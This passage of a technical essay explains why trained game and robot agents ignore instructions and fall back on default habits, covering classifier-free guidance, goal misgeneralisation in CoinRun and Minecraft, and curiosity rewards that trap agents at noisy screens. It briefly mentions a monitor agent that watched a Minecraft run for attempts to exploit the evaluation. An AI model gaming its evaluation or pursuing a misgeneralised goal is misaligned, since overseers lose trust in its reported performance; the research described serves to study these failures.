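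Lifshitz and colleagues built STEVE-1 from VPT without captions. They picked a moment in recorded play between 15 and 200 frames ahead and gave the policy a numerical summary of that moment as the goal for the frames leading up to it. Each goal therefore matched something the player really did. A second, smaller model converts typed instructions into summaries of the same kind. About a quarter of the training frames came from VPT agents playing by themselves, and the team occasionally swapped one agent for another mid-episode or spun the player to face a new direction. These changes made the agent's past behaviour less useful for predicting what it would do next, and the goal more useful.

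Even so, the policy often ignored its instruction and acted as it had before the extra training.

### Subtracting the habit

To counter this, Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed *classifier-free guidance* from image generation. During training they removed the goal from the input 10% of the time, so that one network learned to act both with a goal and without one. During play, the network scores every possible action twice at each step. The score of an action is called its *logit*, and a gap of 1 between two logits means that one action is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The agent acts on the combination

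logits = (1 + λ) f(goal) − λ f(no goal),

where f(goal) stands for the logits with the instruction, f(no goal) for the logits without it, and λ sets how much of the habit to subtract.

Take the tree again, with two actions, running past and chopping. Set the logit for chopping to 0. Without a goal the policy runs past 80% of the time, so running has a logit of ln(80/20) = 1.39. With the instruction to chop wood it runs past 60% of the time, and the logit is ln(60/40) = 0.41. With λ = 5, the combined logit for running is

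6 × 0.41 − 5 × 1.39 ≈ −4.5,

and the agent runs past the tree about 1% of the time. The instruction had moved the odds only a little, and guidance applied the same shift five more times.

The last column of the table below shows the same calculation for "go explore", assuming this instruction raises the chance of running from 80% to 90%.

| λ | Chops, told to chop wood | Runs, told to explore |
|---|---|---|
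| 0 | 40% | 90% |
| 1 | 64% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 99.8% |

Guidance makes chopping two and a half times as common but barely affects running, which the agent was already doing most of the time. STEVE-1 shows a similar pattern. Compared with no guidance, tuning λ increased the seeds the agent collected 23-fold, the wood 15-fold and the dirt 7.5-fold. The best values of λ were about 5 to 7. Distance travelled rose only 1.7-fold, so judging guidance by distance alone would miss most of its effect.

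Guidance can only amplify a response that the policy already has. If the logits are the same with and without the goal, the formula returns f(no goal) for every λ. A large λ also amplifies accidental differences between the two sets of logits, which may be why STEVE-1's performance dropped at values above 7. Robotics researchers still use the method and also run into problems with large λ. *Habilis-β* (2026) uses it to control how strongly the instruction overrides a robot's learned habits, warns that high settings can cause overly aggressive motion, and rescales the result to keep it stable.

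Cai and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to GROOT because in some tasks, such as making obsidian by pouring water and lava together, its behaviour was mixed with an apparent intention to travel around. GROOT takes a video as its goal, so they ran the network twice, once with a video of the task and once with a video of somebody travelling freely, and used the second set of logits in place of f(no goal). With λ at 1.5, this raised the success rate on a digging task and on making obsidian, building a snow golem and enchanting a sword.

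Unlike STEVE-1, which subtracts whatever the agent does without a goal, this version subtracts one named habit, so somebody first has to watch the agent to identify it. Cai and colleagues regarded this method as a patch and thought removing the bias during training would be better.

### When distance and the other tasks disagree

A small experiment on GROOT shows that a change to an agent can improve its distance score while worsening almost all its other scores. GROOT compresses its goal video into one or more lists of numbers, called *condition slots*, which the policy uses as it plays. Cai and colleagues compared a version with one slot to a version with three.

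| Task and measure | One slot | Three slots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and explore: distance | 54.0 | 59.0 | +9% |
| Build a pillar: height | 37.6 | 13.3 | −65% |
| Collect grass: number | 23.8 | 5.6 | −76% |
| Collect seagrass: number | 3.3 | 0.9 | −73% |
| Collect dirt: number | 6.2 | 5.4 | −13% |
| Mine stone: number | 12.2 | 11.2 | −8% |

Anyone choosing between the two versions by distance would pick the one whose pillar was about a third as high. Cai and colleagues suspected that the extra slots made the learned goals generalise less well. That would fit the table, since an agent whose goals generalise less well loses least on the task closest to its default behaviour.

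The table can't establish this, however. It compares only two versions and gives one average per task with no margin of error, so the 9% gain in distance may be noise. The drops in pillar height and grass are much less likely to be due to chance. Distance was measured only on the running task, so the results don't show whether the three-slot agent ran off when it should have been collecting grass or stood in the grass doing nothing useful. Recording distance in every task would have shown which it did.

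By contrast, STEVE-1's distance score did depend on the instruction. When told to explore, it travelled 4.3 times as far as VPT did with no instruction. Such an increase would not have been possible if VPT did nothing but run by default. The version of VPT used in the comparison had extra training on the opening minutes of the game, when people stop to gather wood and craft, and these stops reduce the distance an agent covers. With the relevant instructions, STEVE-1 also collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT. These ratios are rough, since Lifshitz and colleagues ran only ten episodes of two and a half minutes for each instruction.

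Lifshitz and colleagues also tracked how these abilities grew with training. Distance travelled did not improve noticeably after 20 million frames, an eighth of the full training run, while wood and dirt collection stayed roughly level until 60 million frames and then rose quickly. They suspected that distance was an easy task because it is close to VPT's default behaviour. If they had tracked only distance, they could have stopped training before the agent learned to collect wood on request.

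### A default that heads for trees

An agent's default behaviour depends on its training and may not involve running away. Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train VPT(rl), a version of VPT, to make a diamond pickaxe, rewarding it for each item along the way, starting with logs. According to Cai and colleagues, the agent looks for trees first wherever it is placed. It finished last on SkillForge, below the versions of VPT trained only by imitation.

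Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied this agent in *Interpretability in Action*. At the start of an episode, it goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and works through the remaining steps. It gets an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, diamonds in 20% and the diamond pickaxe in 2%. In one trial, they gave it enough logs for a crafting table at the outset, but it picked the logs up in its inventory, dropped them and left to find trees. They then needed more than 500 episodes to see this again, and in most of those the agent used the logs sensibly. A recording of an agent falling back on its habits may therefore show something it rarely does.

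VPT(rl) ignores instructions as much as an agent that runs away does, but it would score much lower on distance. On "collect wood", its default behaviour would look like following the instruction. An evaluator who checks only for high distance would therefore miss some agents that ignore their goals, and success on a single task doesn't show that an agent followed the instruction.

In another experiment, Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and held it in place with invisible barriers. In roughly 30% of episodes the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches, apparently because it mistook the villager for a tree trunk.

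### Goal misgeneralisation

Jucys and colleagues call the attack on the villager a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation keeps its skills but uses them towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the best-known demonstration, using CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level, with a coin at the far right and deadly obstacles in between. The level ends when the player dies, takes the coin or runs out of time.

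Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

The reward was correct throughout. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward on every level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

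Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level to check that it had learned a direction and not a place. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The agent also had a second component, the *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to them.

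An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could simply reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score doesn't show that it was even partly trying to get the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for it far more often. At the baseline's rate of accidental success, an agent that ignored the coin would have missed it in at most about 1% of all training levels, which was still enough to teach the agent a good deal about what the reward was for. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere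 in the level.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is closer to the chest task. The agent collects keys in a maze, each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the team tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A count of objects collected would have risen while the agent spent time on keys it didn't need.

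Unlike the bicycle rider that circled its starting point and earned a high score on a badly designed reward, the CoinRun agent earns a low score on a well-designed one. An evaluator can therefore detect the failure by checking on new levels whether the agent earns the reward for collecting the coin. If the evaluator measured only progress along the level, the agent would get a full score.

It is less clear whether an agent that runs across Minecraft by default has misgeneralised a goal or has no goal at all. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent's path would be more probable for an agent pursuing some objective than for one following a fixed routine. They could calculate this in a small grid world, but note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Lifshitz and colleagues use "goal misgeneralisation" for a more specific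 mistake by STEVE-1. When its goal is a video of somebody punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that instead. They noticed that such mistakes became less common with more training data.

### Later agents

VPT, STEVE-1 and GROOT date from 2022 and 2023, and newer Minecraft agents follow instructions better. *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the older agents and a successor on 100 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The table gives success rates for six of the eight task groups.

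| Task group | VPT, no instruction | STEVE-1, text instruction | GROOT-2, text instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 20% | 9% | 43% |
| Combat | 11% | 12% | 40% |
| Mine | 7% | 6% | 37% |
| Plant | 22% | 33% | 75% |
| Interact | 21% | 53% | 55% |
| Ride | 7% | 54% | 46% |

The VPT column shows how well an agent can score without an instruction. In hunting, VPT scored higher than STEVE-1 did with an instruction, and in combat and mining the two scored about the same. In riding, STEVE-1's instruction clearly helped. The same agent can follow one kind of instruction and not benefit from another, so an average over all tasks would hide this difference. GROOT-2 scored higher than VPT in every group, but the comparison doesn't include GROOT-2 without an instruction, so some of its 43% in hunting could come from better default behaviour.

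The GROOT-2 paper also describes how an agent can come to ignore its goal entirely. Agents in this family learn to compress a video into a short code and act on it. Training penalises both errors in predicting the player's actions and the amount of information in the code. If the picture on the screen already predicts most actions, an empty code may give the lowest penalty. The policy then acts on the picture alone, which researchers call *posterior collapse*. If the code contains too much information, the agent copies the video move by move and may walk into lava on the way to a diamond because the video showed no lava at that spot. Cai and colleagues added a small set of labelled demonstrations so that the code had to represent what a person would mean by the task.

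Other teams changed what the agent receives as a goal. In *ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a user marks the target object in their own camera view, which makes the goal clearer than a sentence or a video does. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (2026) found that a simulated human body moved coherently, but that a picture of the goal did not meaningfully steer it, because the picture doesn't show what pose the body should end in. Waypoints worked better than the picture.

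*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to label recorded play in Crafter with instructions that the agent happened to carry out, then trains the agent on those labels. The prompt forbids instructions about moving or exploring. Almost any stretch of play would satisfy "explore", so training on that label would presumably reinforce the agent's default behaviour.

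The strongest Minecraft agents are now language models that write code to control the player. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a team that completed the game. A separate agent, which never played, watched for attempts to exploit flaws in the environment or the evaluation and flagged none. An agent that fell back on wandering could not have completed the game. But the run's only objective was the one the game itself sets, so the run can't show how readily the team would drop that objective for another.

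Default behaviour is still easy to find in robots. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six policies that turn camera images and a sentence into movements of a simulated robot arm. The arm was in a kitchen where it could do any of ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. When the instruction was an empty string, all six policies moved the arm in every one of 200 episodes. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of episodes, depending on the policy.

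A policy can have a strong default like this and still obey a real instruction. Jang and colleagues cite earlier work in the same kitchen, where one robot policy was given the instruction for a different task and completed it in 97% of episodes. They also cite a test on another set of scenes, where researchers changed the object named in the instruction and four policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The likely explanation is the same as for CoinRun. In the kitchen, ten tasks share one layout, so a policy can identify the task only from the instruction. Most of the other scene sets in that benchmark have one task per layout, so a policy can learn to recognise the scene and ignore the instruction.

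Jang and colleagues tried three ways to keep the arm still when there was nothing to do. The first, adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, stopped none of the six policies. The second compares the policy's first planned movements with and without the instruction, as guidance does, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. This worked on empty or meaningless inputs for five of the six policies. The third was extra training that included examples with no real instruction, where the correct response was to hold still. After this training, the robot completed no tasks on such inputs, but its arm stayed in place reliably in only one of three training runs, and it still started to move when the instruction described something impossible.

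## Curiosity rewards and the traps they create

Unlike VPT, which learned to run around by imitating people who did, some agents wander because their designers reward them for it. When the task reward is too rare to learn from, designers add a curiosity reward based on novelty, surprise or learning.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a maze from the game *Doom*, with nine rooms and corridors between them. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else, and each attempt stops after 2,100 steps. From the farthest room, even the best route takes about 350 steps. Random moves may never get an agent there, so Pathak and colleagues trained theirs on a sum,

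r = r_curiosity + r_task,

where r_task is almost always zero. How much weight each part should get is a separate problem. Until the agent first finds the vest, the curiosity reward alone shapes its behaviour, so its exact definition matters a great deal.

### Counting visits

The simplest curiosity reward depends on how often the agent has been in each state. If n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, the agent receives

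1/n(s) or 1/√n(s).

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes two novelty rewards, 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a cell. Both treat rarely visited cells as new. The first visit to a cell earns 1 under either formula, and the hundredth earns 0.01 under 1/n or 0.1 under 1/√n. With 1/√n, a hundred visits to one cell earn about 19 in total, while one visit to each of a hundred cells earns 100.

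This reward has the same weakness as a coverage score. The agent that opens the chest would earn the least of the three agents in the field.

Counting also works poorly when the state is an image. Two frames of a three-dimensional game are rarely identical, so nearly every frame has a count of one, and the agent gets as much reward in a familiar room as in an unfamiliar one. *Pseudo-counts* address this by fitting a statistical model to the frames seen so far and giving a frame a higher count if the agent has seen similar ones.

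### Prediction error

Another approach is to train a network, called a *forward model*, to predict the next picture from the current picture and the agent's action. The agent is rewarded when the prediction is wrong. The network makes larger errors in unfamiliar surroundings, so an agent that seeks out errors should end up exploring.

Predicting every pixel causes trouble, however. Pathak and colleagues describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The model can't predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves have no effect on it. They wanted a reward that responded to things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as a car with another driver, but ignored the leaves. Their method works as follows:

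1. An encoder, φ, compresses each picture into a list of 288 numbers, called *features*.
2. An *inverse model* looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training adjusts the encoder to improve these guesses. The leaves give no clue to the action, so the encoder has no reason to record them.
3. A forward model predicts the next features, φ̂(s_{t+1}), from the current features and the action.
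4. The agent receives (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖², which is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, scaled by a constant.

Here "new" means that the forward model cannot yet predict the result of an action. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) points out that the formula has no term for unvisited places. Visiting them is just one way for the agent to be surprised. A tenth meadow that looks and behaves like the first nine would earn little, so this reward probably gives a Minecraft agent less reason to run in a straight line than a visit count does.

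### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' method, *random network distillation* (RND), does not predict the future. It starts with a neural network f that has random weights and never changes. This network turns each picture x into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers for the pictures that the agent sees, and the curiosity reward is its remaining error:

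‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The second network, f̂, becomes accurate on the kinds of picture it has trained on and stays inaccurate on the rest, so "new" means that a picture looks unlike the ones the agent has seen. In principle f̂ could learn to copy f perfectly on every possible picture, and the reward would then vanish everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training f̂ on images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on the other digit fell only as it saw more examples of that digit.

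According to the same paper, a prediction can be wrong because the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity to get it right, or training failed to find the right answer. Only a shortage of examples is a good reason to explore. RND was built to rule out randomness and lack of capacity by using an f that always gives the same output for the same picture and an f̂ that can copy it.

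The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. With only a curiosity reward, the RND agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. With the game score added to its reward, it averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a curiosity reward and 4,753 for human players.

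A version that used the error of a forward model scored only 400 because it learned to go back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to sometimes repeat the player's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not know whether one more step would take it through. The crossing never became predictable, and the agent kept getting curiosity reward for it.

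Once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it would also jump back and forth over a moving skull or walk in and out between laser gates. The paper suggests that such dangerous situations are hard to get into and so stay rare in the agent's experience. RND also helped little with long-term planning. To finish the level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors by leaving easier doors shut, which the agent rarely did.

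### Fifty-four environments with no task reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. These were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, a juggling task, a simulated robot ant and two mazes. The agents received no task reward and no signal that a game had ended. Their reward was the *surprisal* of what happened next,

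−log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t),

where x_t is the picture at step t and p is the probability that the forward model gave to the outcome. An outcome with a one-in-two chance earns 0.69, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance earns 4.6. In practice the team used the squared error of the forward model, which is equivalent under a simple assumption about the shape of the errors.

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared four kinds of features: raw pixels, features from an inverse model, features from a network that learns to compress images, and the output of a fixed random network. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Although the game score played no part in training, agents using inverse-model features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using random features did so in 70%.

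In *Mario*, a curious agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In *Pong*, curious agents controlled both paddles, and their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

But in about a quarter of the Atari games, the agents with inverse-model features did not beat random play, which is a weak baseline. In some, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random play. The paper suggests that the score in these games may have little to do with exploration, or that the agents may have explored inefficiently.

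Burda and colleagues attribute the successes to game design, since designers guide players through a game by making progress lead to new things. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores for each brick that disappears. Every hit also leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. When the player runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore gets more curiosity reward by hitting bricks and staying alive, which is also how a player scores.

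This explanation depends on having removed the end-of-episode signal. Reinforcement learning normally stops adding up rewards when the player dies, so any steady positive reward gives the agent a reason to survive. Suppose an agent receives 1 at every step whatever it does, with γ = 0.99. Its discounted total is about 39.5 if it dies after 50 steps and 100 if it never dies. Such a reward is enough for a high score in *Breakout* without any curiosity, because a player who survives longer hits more bricks. The curiosity reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so it would have had the same side effect, and the end-of-episode signal would have revealed part of the goal to the agent. The team therefore kept adding up rewards after death, which made dying an ordinary step that returned the agent to a familiar starting screen.

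The agreement between curiosity and score in these games is weak evidence that the two will agree in open worlds. The games' designers made success lead to new things and failure lead back to familiar ones. Minecraft is not arranged that way for a task like "open the chest". An agent at the villager's house can find new ground in every direction, and the chest is one object among many.

*Mario* is a particularly poor guide because the player advances by moving right. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, note that distance covered and task reward are equivalent in that game. A high score there can't show whether a curious agent would do anything useful in an environment where covering distance doesn't guarantee success. The robot ant in the 54 environments was closer to that situation. Its task reward measured progress along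 a track, but the curious agent learned something like walking and was free to go in any direction, so the task reward was a poor measure of its exploration.

### The noisy-TV problem

The leaves in the breeze and the doorway in *Montezuma's Revenge* are examples of the *noisy-TV problem*. The name comes from a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves it.

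Suppose an agent's reward is its squared prediction error. In a new room the error starts at 1 and halves with each visit. The room also has a screen whose pixels are black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible guess for a pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent watches.

| Visit | Reward from the new room | Reward from the random screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
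| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

From the fourth visit on, the screen gives the agent more reward than the room does. The room's total reward can never exceed 2, and the screen's total reaches 2 after eight visits and keeps growing.

Whether the agent leaves for another new room depends on how far away the room is. Suppose walking through familiar corridors earns nothing. An agent that walks three steps to a new room and spends two steps there earns 1.5 in five steps, or 0.3 per step, which is better than the screen. If the room is four steps away, the best the agent can average is exactly 0.25. If the room is any farther, the agent earns more by staying at the screen. The same formula can therefore keep one agent in front of a screen and another running across open country, where something unfamiliar is always a few steps ahead.

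A television can trap a curious agent even without showing static. Savinov and Lillicrap describe one with a limited number of channels and a remote control that picks a channel at random. With ten channels, the agent will guess the next one wrong about nine times in ten, even after it has seen every programme.

### Which agents get stuck

To test the thought experiment, Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms, with the only task reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found it. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

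The slowdown affected agents with inverse-model features, which Pathak and colleagues had expected to ignore randomness. Those features leave out anything that doesn't help predict the agent's action, such as the leaves moving in the breeze. A change of channel does help, because it shows that the agent pressed the button.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, and gave them an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Agents that predicted pixels, agents with inverse-model features, and RND agents all fell into the trap. RND's reward for any one photograph should fade once the agent has seen it often enough. However, each photograph is new the first time it appears, so a large enough collection can keep the agent occupied for a very long time.

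| Curiosity reward | What it treats as new | What can trap the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | A state with few visits | Random pictures, if each picture counts as a state |
| Prediction error in pixels | Any change on the screen that the model can't predict | Any randomness in view |
| Prediction error in inverse-model features | An unpredictable result of the agent's own action | Randomness that the agent can trigger |
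| Random network distillation | A picture unlike earlier ones | A large supply of new pictures |

Traps also occur in environments that weren't designed to contain them. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives around mazes robbing banks. Each time the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks move to random places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed that an agent with inverse-model features kept going in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the banks or the explosions. This raised its score, since banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The team also measured how much of the maze the car covered and found that coverage fell sharply as the score rose, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

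Savinov and Lillicrap found another natural trap in a three-dimensional maze where the agent carried a laser-like gadget. The gadget was useless for the task, but an agent using the reward from Pathak and colleagues kept marking the walls with it. The marks were predictable in theory, but apparently too hard for the agent's model to predict.

One remedy is to compare each new view with a memory of earlier ones. A second network estimates how many steps apart two views are, and the agent gets a reward only for views that are far from everything in memory. A television with ten channels soon stops producing rewards, because all ten programmes are in memory. The method would still fail if the television showed an endless supply of new pictures.

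### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to separate error that more experience would remove, which statisticians call *epistemic*, from error that no amount of experience can remove, which they call *aleatoric*. Their forward model makes two predictions at each step, one for the next picture and one, σ̂², for how wrong the first is likely to be. The agent's reward is

(prediction error)² − η σ̂²,

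averaged over the pixels, where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. Once the model has learned that the random screen has σ̂² = 0.25, the screen earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 (with η = 1).

The model learns σ̂² by minimising a penalty of roughly

(error)²/σ̂² + log σ̂².

A high σ̂² reduces the penalty for a large error, but the second term penalizes predicting high noise everywhere. The average penalty is lowest when σ̂² equals the typical squared error.

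With the random photographs in place, this agent did much better than the other three in *Mario* and *Space Invaders*. Without the photographs, RND and inverse-model features still did better than this agent. In *Bank Heist*, subtracting the noise made the car cover more of the maze but lowered the agent's score.

The subtraction is only as good as the noise estimate. The model can mistake a room it has not yet learned for a noisy one, and the agent then loses its curiosity reward for going there. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that the estimates become less reliable on unfamiliar data, and a curious agent spends much of its time collecting such data.

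### Rewarding learning progress

A different remedy is to reward the *drop* in error. In the worked example, the new room gives a reward of 0.5 when its error falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.125 as the error keeps halving. The screen gives no reward because its error doesn't fall. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, the same year he proposed rewarding the error itself. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues still knew of no computationally feasible way to measure the drop.

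Measuring learning progress by comparing a model's error on a picture before and after training on it gives misleading results when the pixels are random. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a pixel that turns out to be white (1). Training moves the prediction to 0.6, and the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The next time, the pixel is black (0). Training moves the prediction back to 0.48, and the error falls from 0.36 to 0.23. The model appears to make progress on every visit, although training only moves its prediction toward the latest pixel value.

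*Learning Progress Monitoring*, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, avoids this. A separate *error model* learns how large the forward model's error usually was before its latest update. The reward is

(expected log error before the update) − (log error now).

The forward model has not yet trained on the picture used for the "now" term, so it can't score well by fitting that picture. For the random screen, the two terms are equal on average, so the reward is about zero. Because the formula uses logarithms, each halving of the error earns the same reward, about 0.69, until the error stops falling. Hou and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

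Hou and colleagues first tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, some with a predictable second digit and some with a random one. Its rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps, and rewarded the random pairs more until then. Hou and colleagues also tried a method that rewards distance from past experience, broadly similar to Savinov and Lillicrap's, and it rewarded the random pairs more throughout the test.

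The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. The new method reached 1,434 places when the middle room had a wall of random pixels and 1,340 when one action brought up random photographs, the most of any method in both cases. The paper's text also ranks it first in the maze without noise, but by the paper's own figures the distance-based method reached 1,276 places there, while the new method's reported average across the three mazes implies about 1,269. Oddly, the new method also reached more places with the noisy wall than without it, so differences of this size may be partly luck. In Atari games with and without the photographs, the new method had the highest score in four of six comparisons.

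Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a broader idea of progress. A step of training can change the model's predictions for every place the agent has been, so they would like to reward the total drop in error over all of them. Recomputing every error at every step would be far too slow, but most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error at some place is 1 when the agent visits it, and later training brings it down to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.1. The drops are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and they add up to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 whatever happened in between. A visit is therefore worth

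(error now) − (error at the end of training).

Nobody knows the second number in advance, so another network, the *critic*, learns to estimate it. If the critic's estimate is too low for a noisy place, the agent keeps going back, and each visit gives the critic another example for correcting its estimate.

The test uses a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half has a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random picture every time. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and takes 35,000 steps. The table shows how badly its model then predicts the left half, averaged over five runs.

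| How the agent chose where to go | Final error in the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| Drop in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Random moves | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to positions | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| The same reward with the true noise level supplied | 1.74 |

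The agent that sought prediction error went to the noisy half within the first few thousand steps and stayed there, so its model learned nothing useful about the learnable half. Curiosity-Critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent that moved at random and 95% for the version given the true noise level.

Four of the curiosity rewards did worse than no curiosity at all, partly because the grid has no walls, so an agent moving at random soon drifts into the learnable half. RND applied to positions should act like a softened visit count, yet it did far better than the exact count, so implementation details may matter as much as the principle behind them. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried their method outside this grid, which is much simpler than a maze seen through a camera, let alone Minecraft.

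Researchers don't fully agree on what learning progress is. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) treats it as an abstract target and uses the term "proxies" for prediction error, the change in that error and the paper's own measure. On this view, the curiosity reward is a proxy for learning progress, which is in turn a proxy for what the designer wanted the agent to do.

### Learnable but pointless tasks

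Even a perfect measure of learning progress could keep rewarding an agent for trivial variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. The agent can learn to make each one, so it never runs out of learning progress.

Zhang and colleagues responded by asking a language model what people would find interesting. In their experiment, they removed the survival tasks from Crafter, assigned the agent tasks, and rewarded it for completing them. They counted 15 of the original tasks as interesting. They added 90 "boring" ones that only changed a number, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that they treated as too hard for the agent ever to complete.

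One agent practised tasks at random, so it spent about 90% of its attempts on impossible ones. A second practised the tasks where its success rate was changing fastest. For a third, GPT-3 also marked which tasks were interesting given what the agent could already do, and the program multiplied the chance of practising each boring task by 0.001. A task counts as learned in the table if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

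| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| Learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

The third agent also learned more of the boring tasks than the second, even though it rarely practised them. Presumably an agent that collects wood well can collect seven pieces without much extra practice.

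Most of the boring tasks here differed from an interesting one only in a number, so they were fairly easy for the language model to identify. It also handled boring tasks that Zhang and colleagues made by joining two tasks or rewording one. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a follow-up in which a language model invents the tasks, compares each new one with the most similar earlier tasks before deciding whether it is interesting enough to keep.

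Unlike the other remedies, OMNI uses curiosity to choose which task the agent practises, based on learning progress and interest. Within an episode, the agent earns reward only by completing that task, so running away earns nothing. This requires a success check for every task, which is often missing in Minecraft. For a kitchen simulation with unlimited possible tasks, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the checks as code. What people generally find interesting can still differ from what a particular user asked for, which may be something as dull as opening one more chest.

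### A curious agent on a desktop

Language-model agents usually work with fixed weights and learn only from the text in their context, which makes some curiosity rewards hard to apply. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) shows that learning progress can't in general be computed from such a model's prediction errors, because the calculation needs the model's error on an event it has already seen.

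Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenExplorer*, did change the weights. They took a small model that reads screenshots, with 3 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning to explore a real Linux desktop with mouse and keyboard. It had no task. A separate world model predicted the next screen, and part of the agent's reward was

1 − similarity(actual screen, predicted screen),

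calculated once for the image and once for the text on it. The agent also earned reward for actions that changed the screen a lot, for reaching screens unlike its earlier ones, and for describing what it was doing in words that matched the screen. An invalid command earned nothing.

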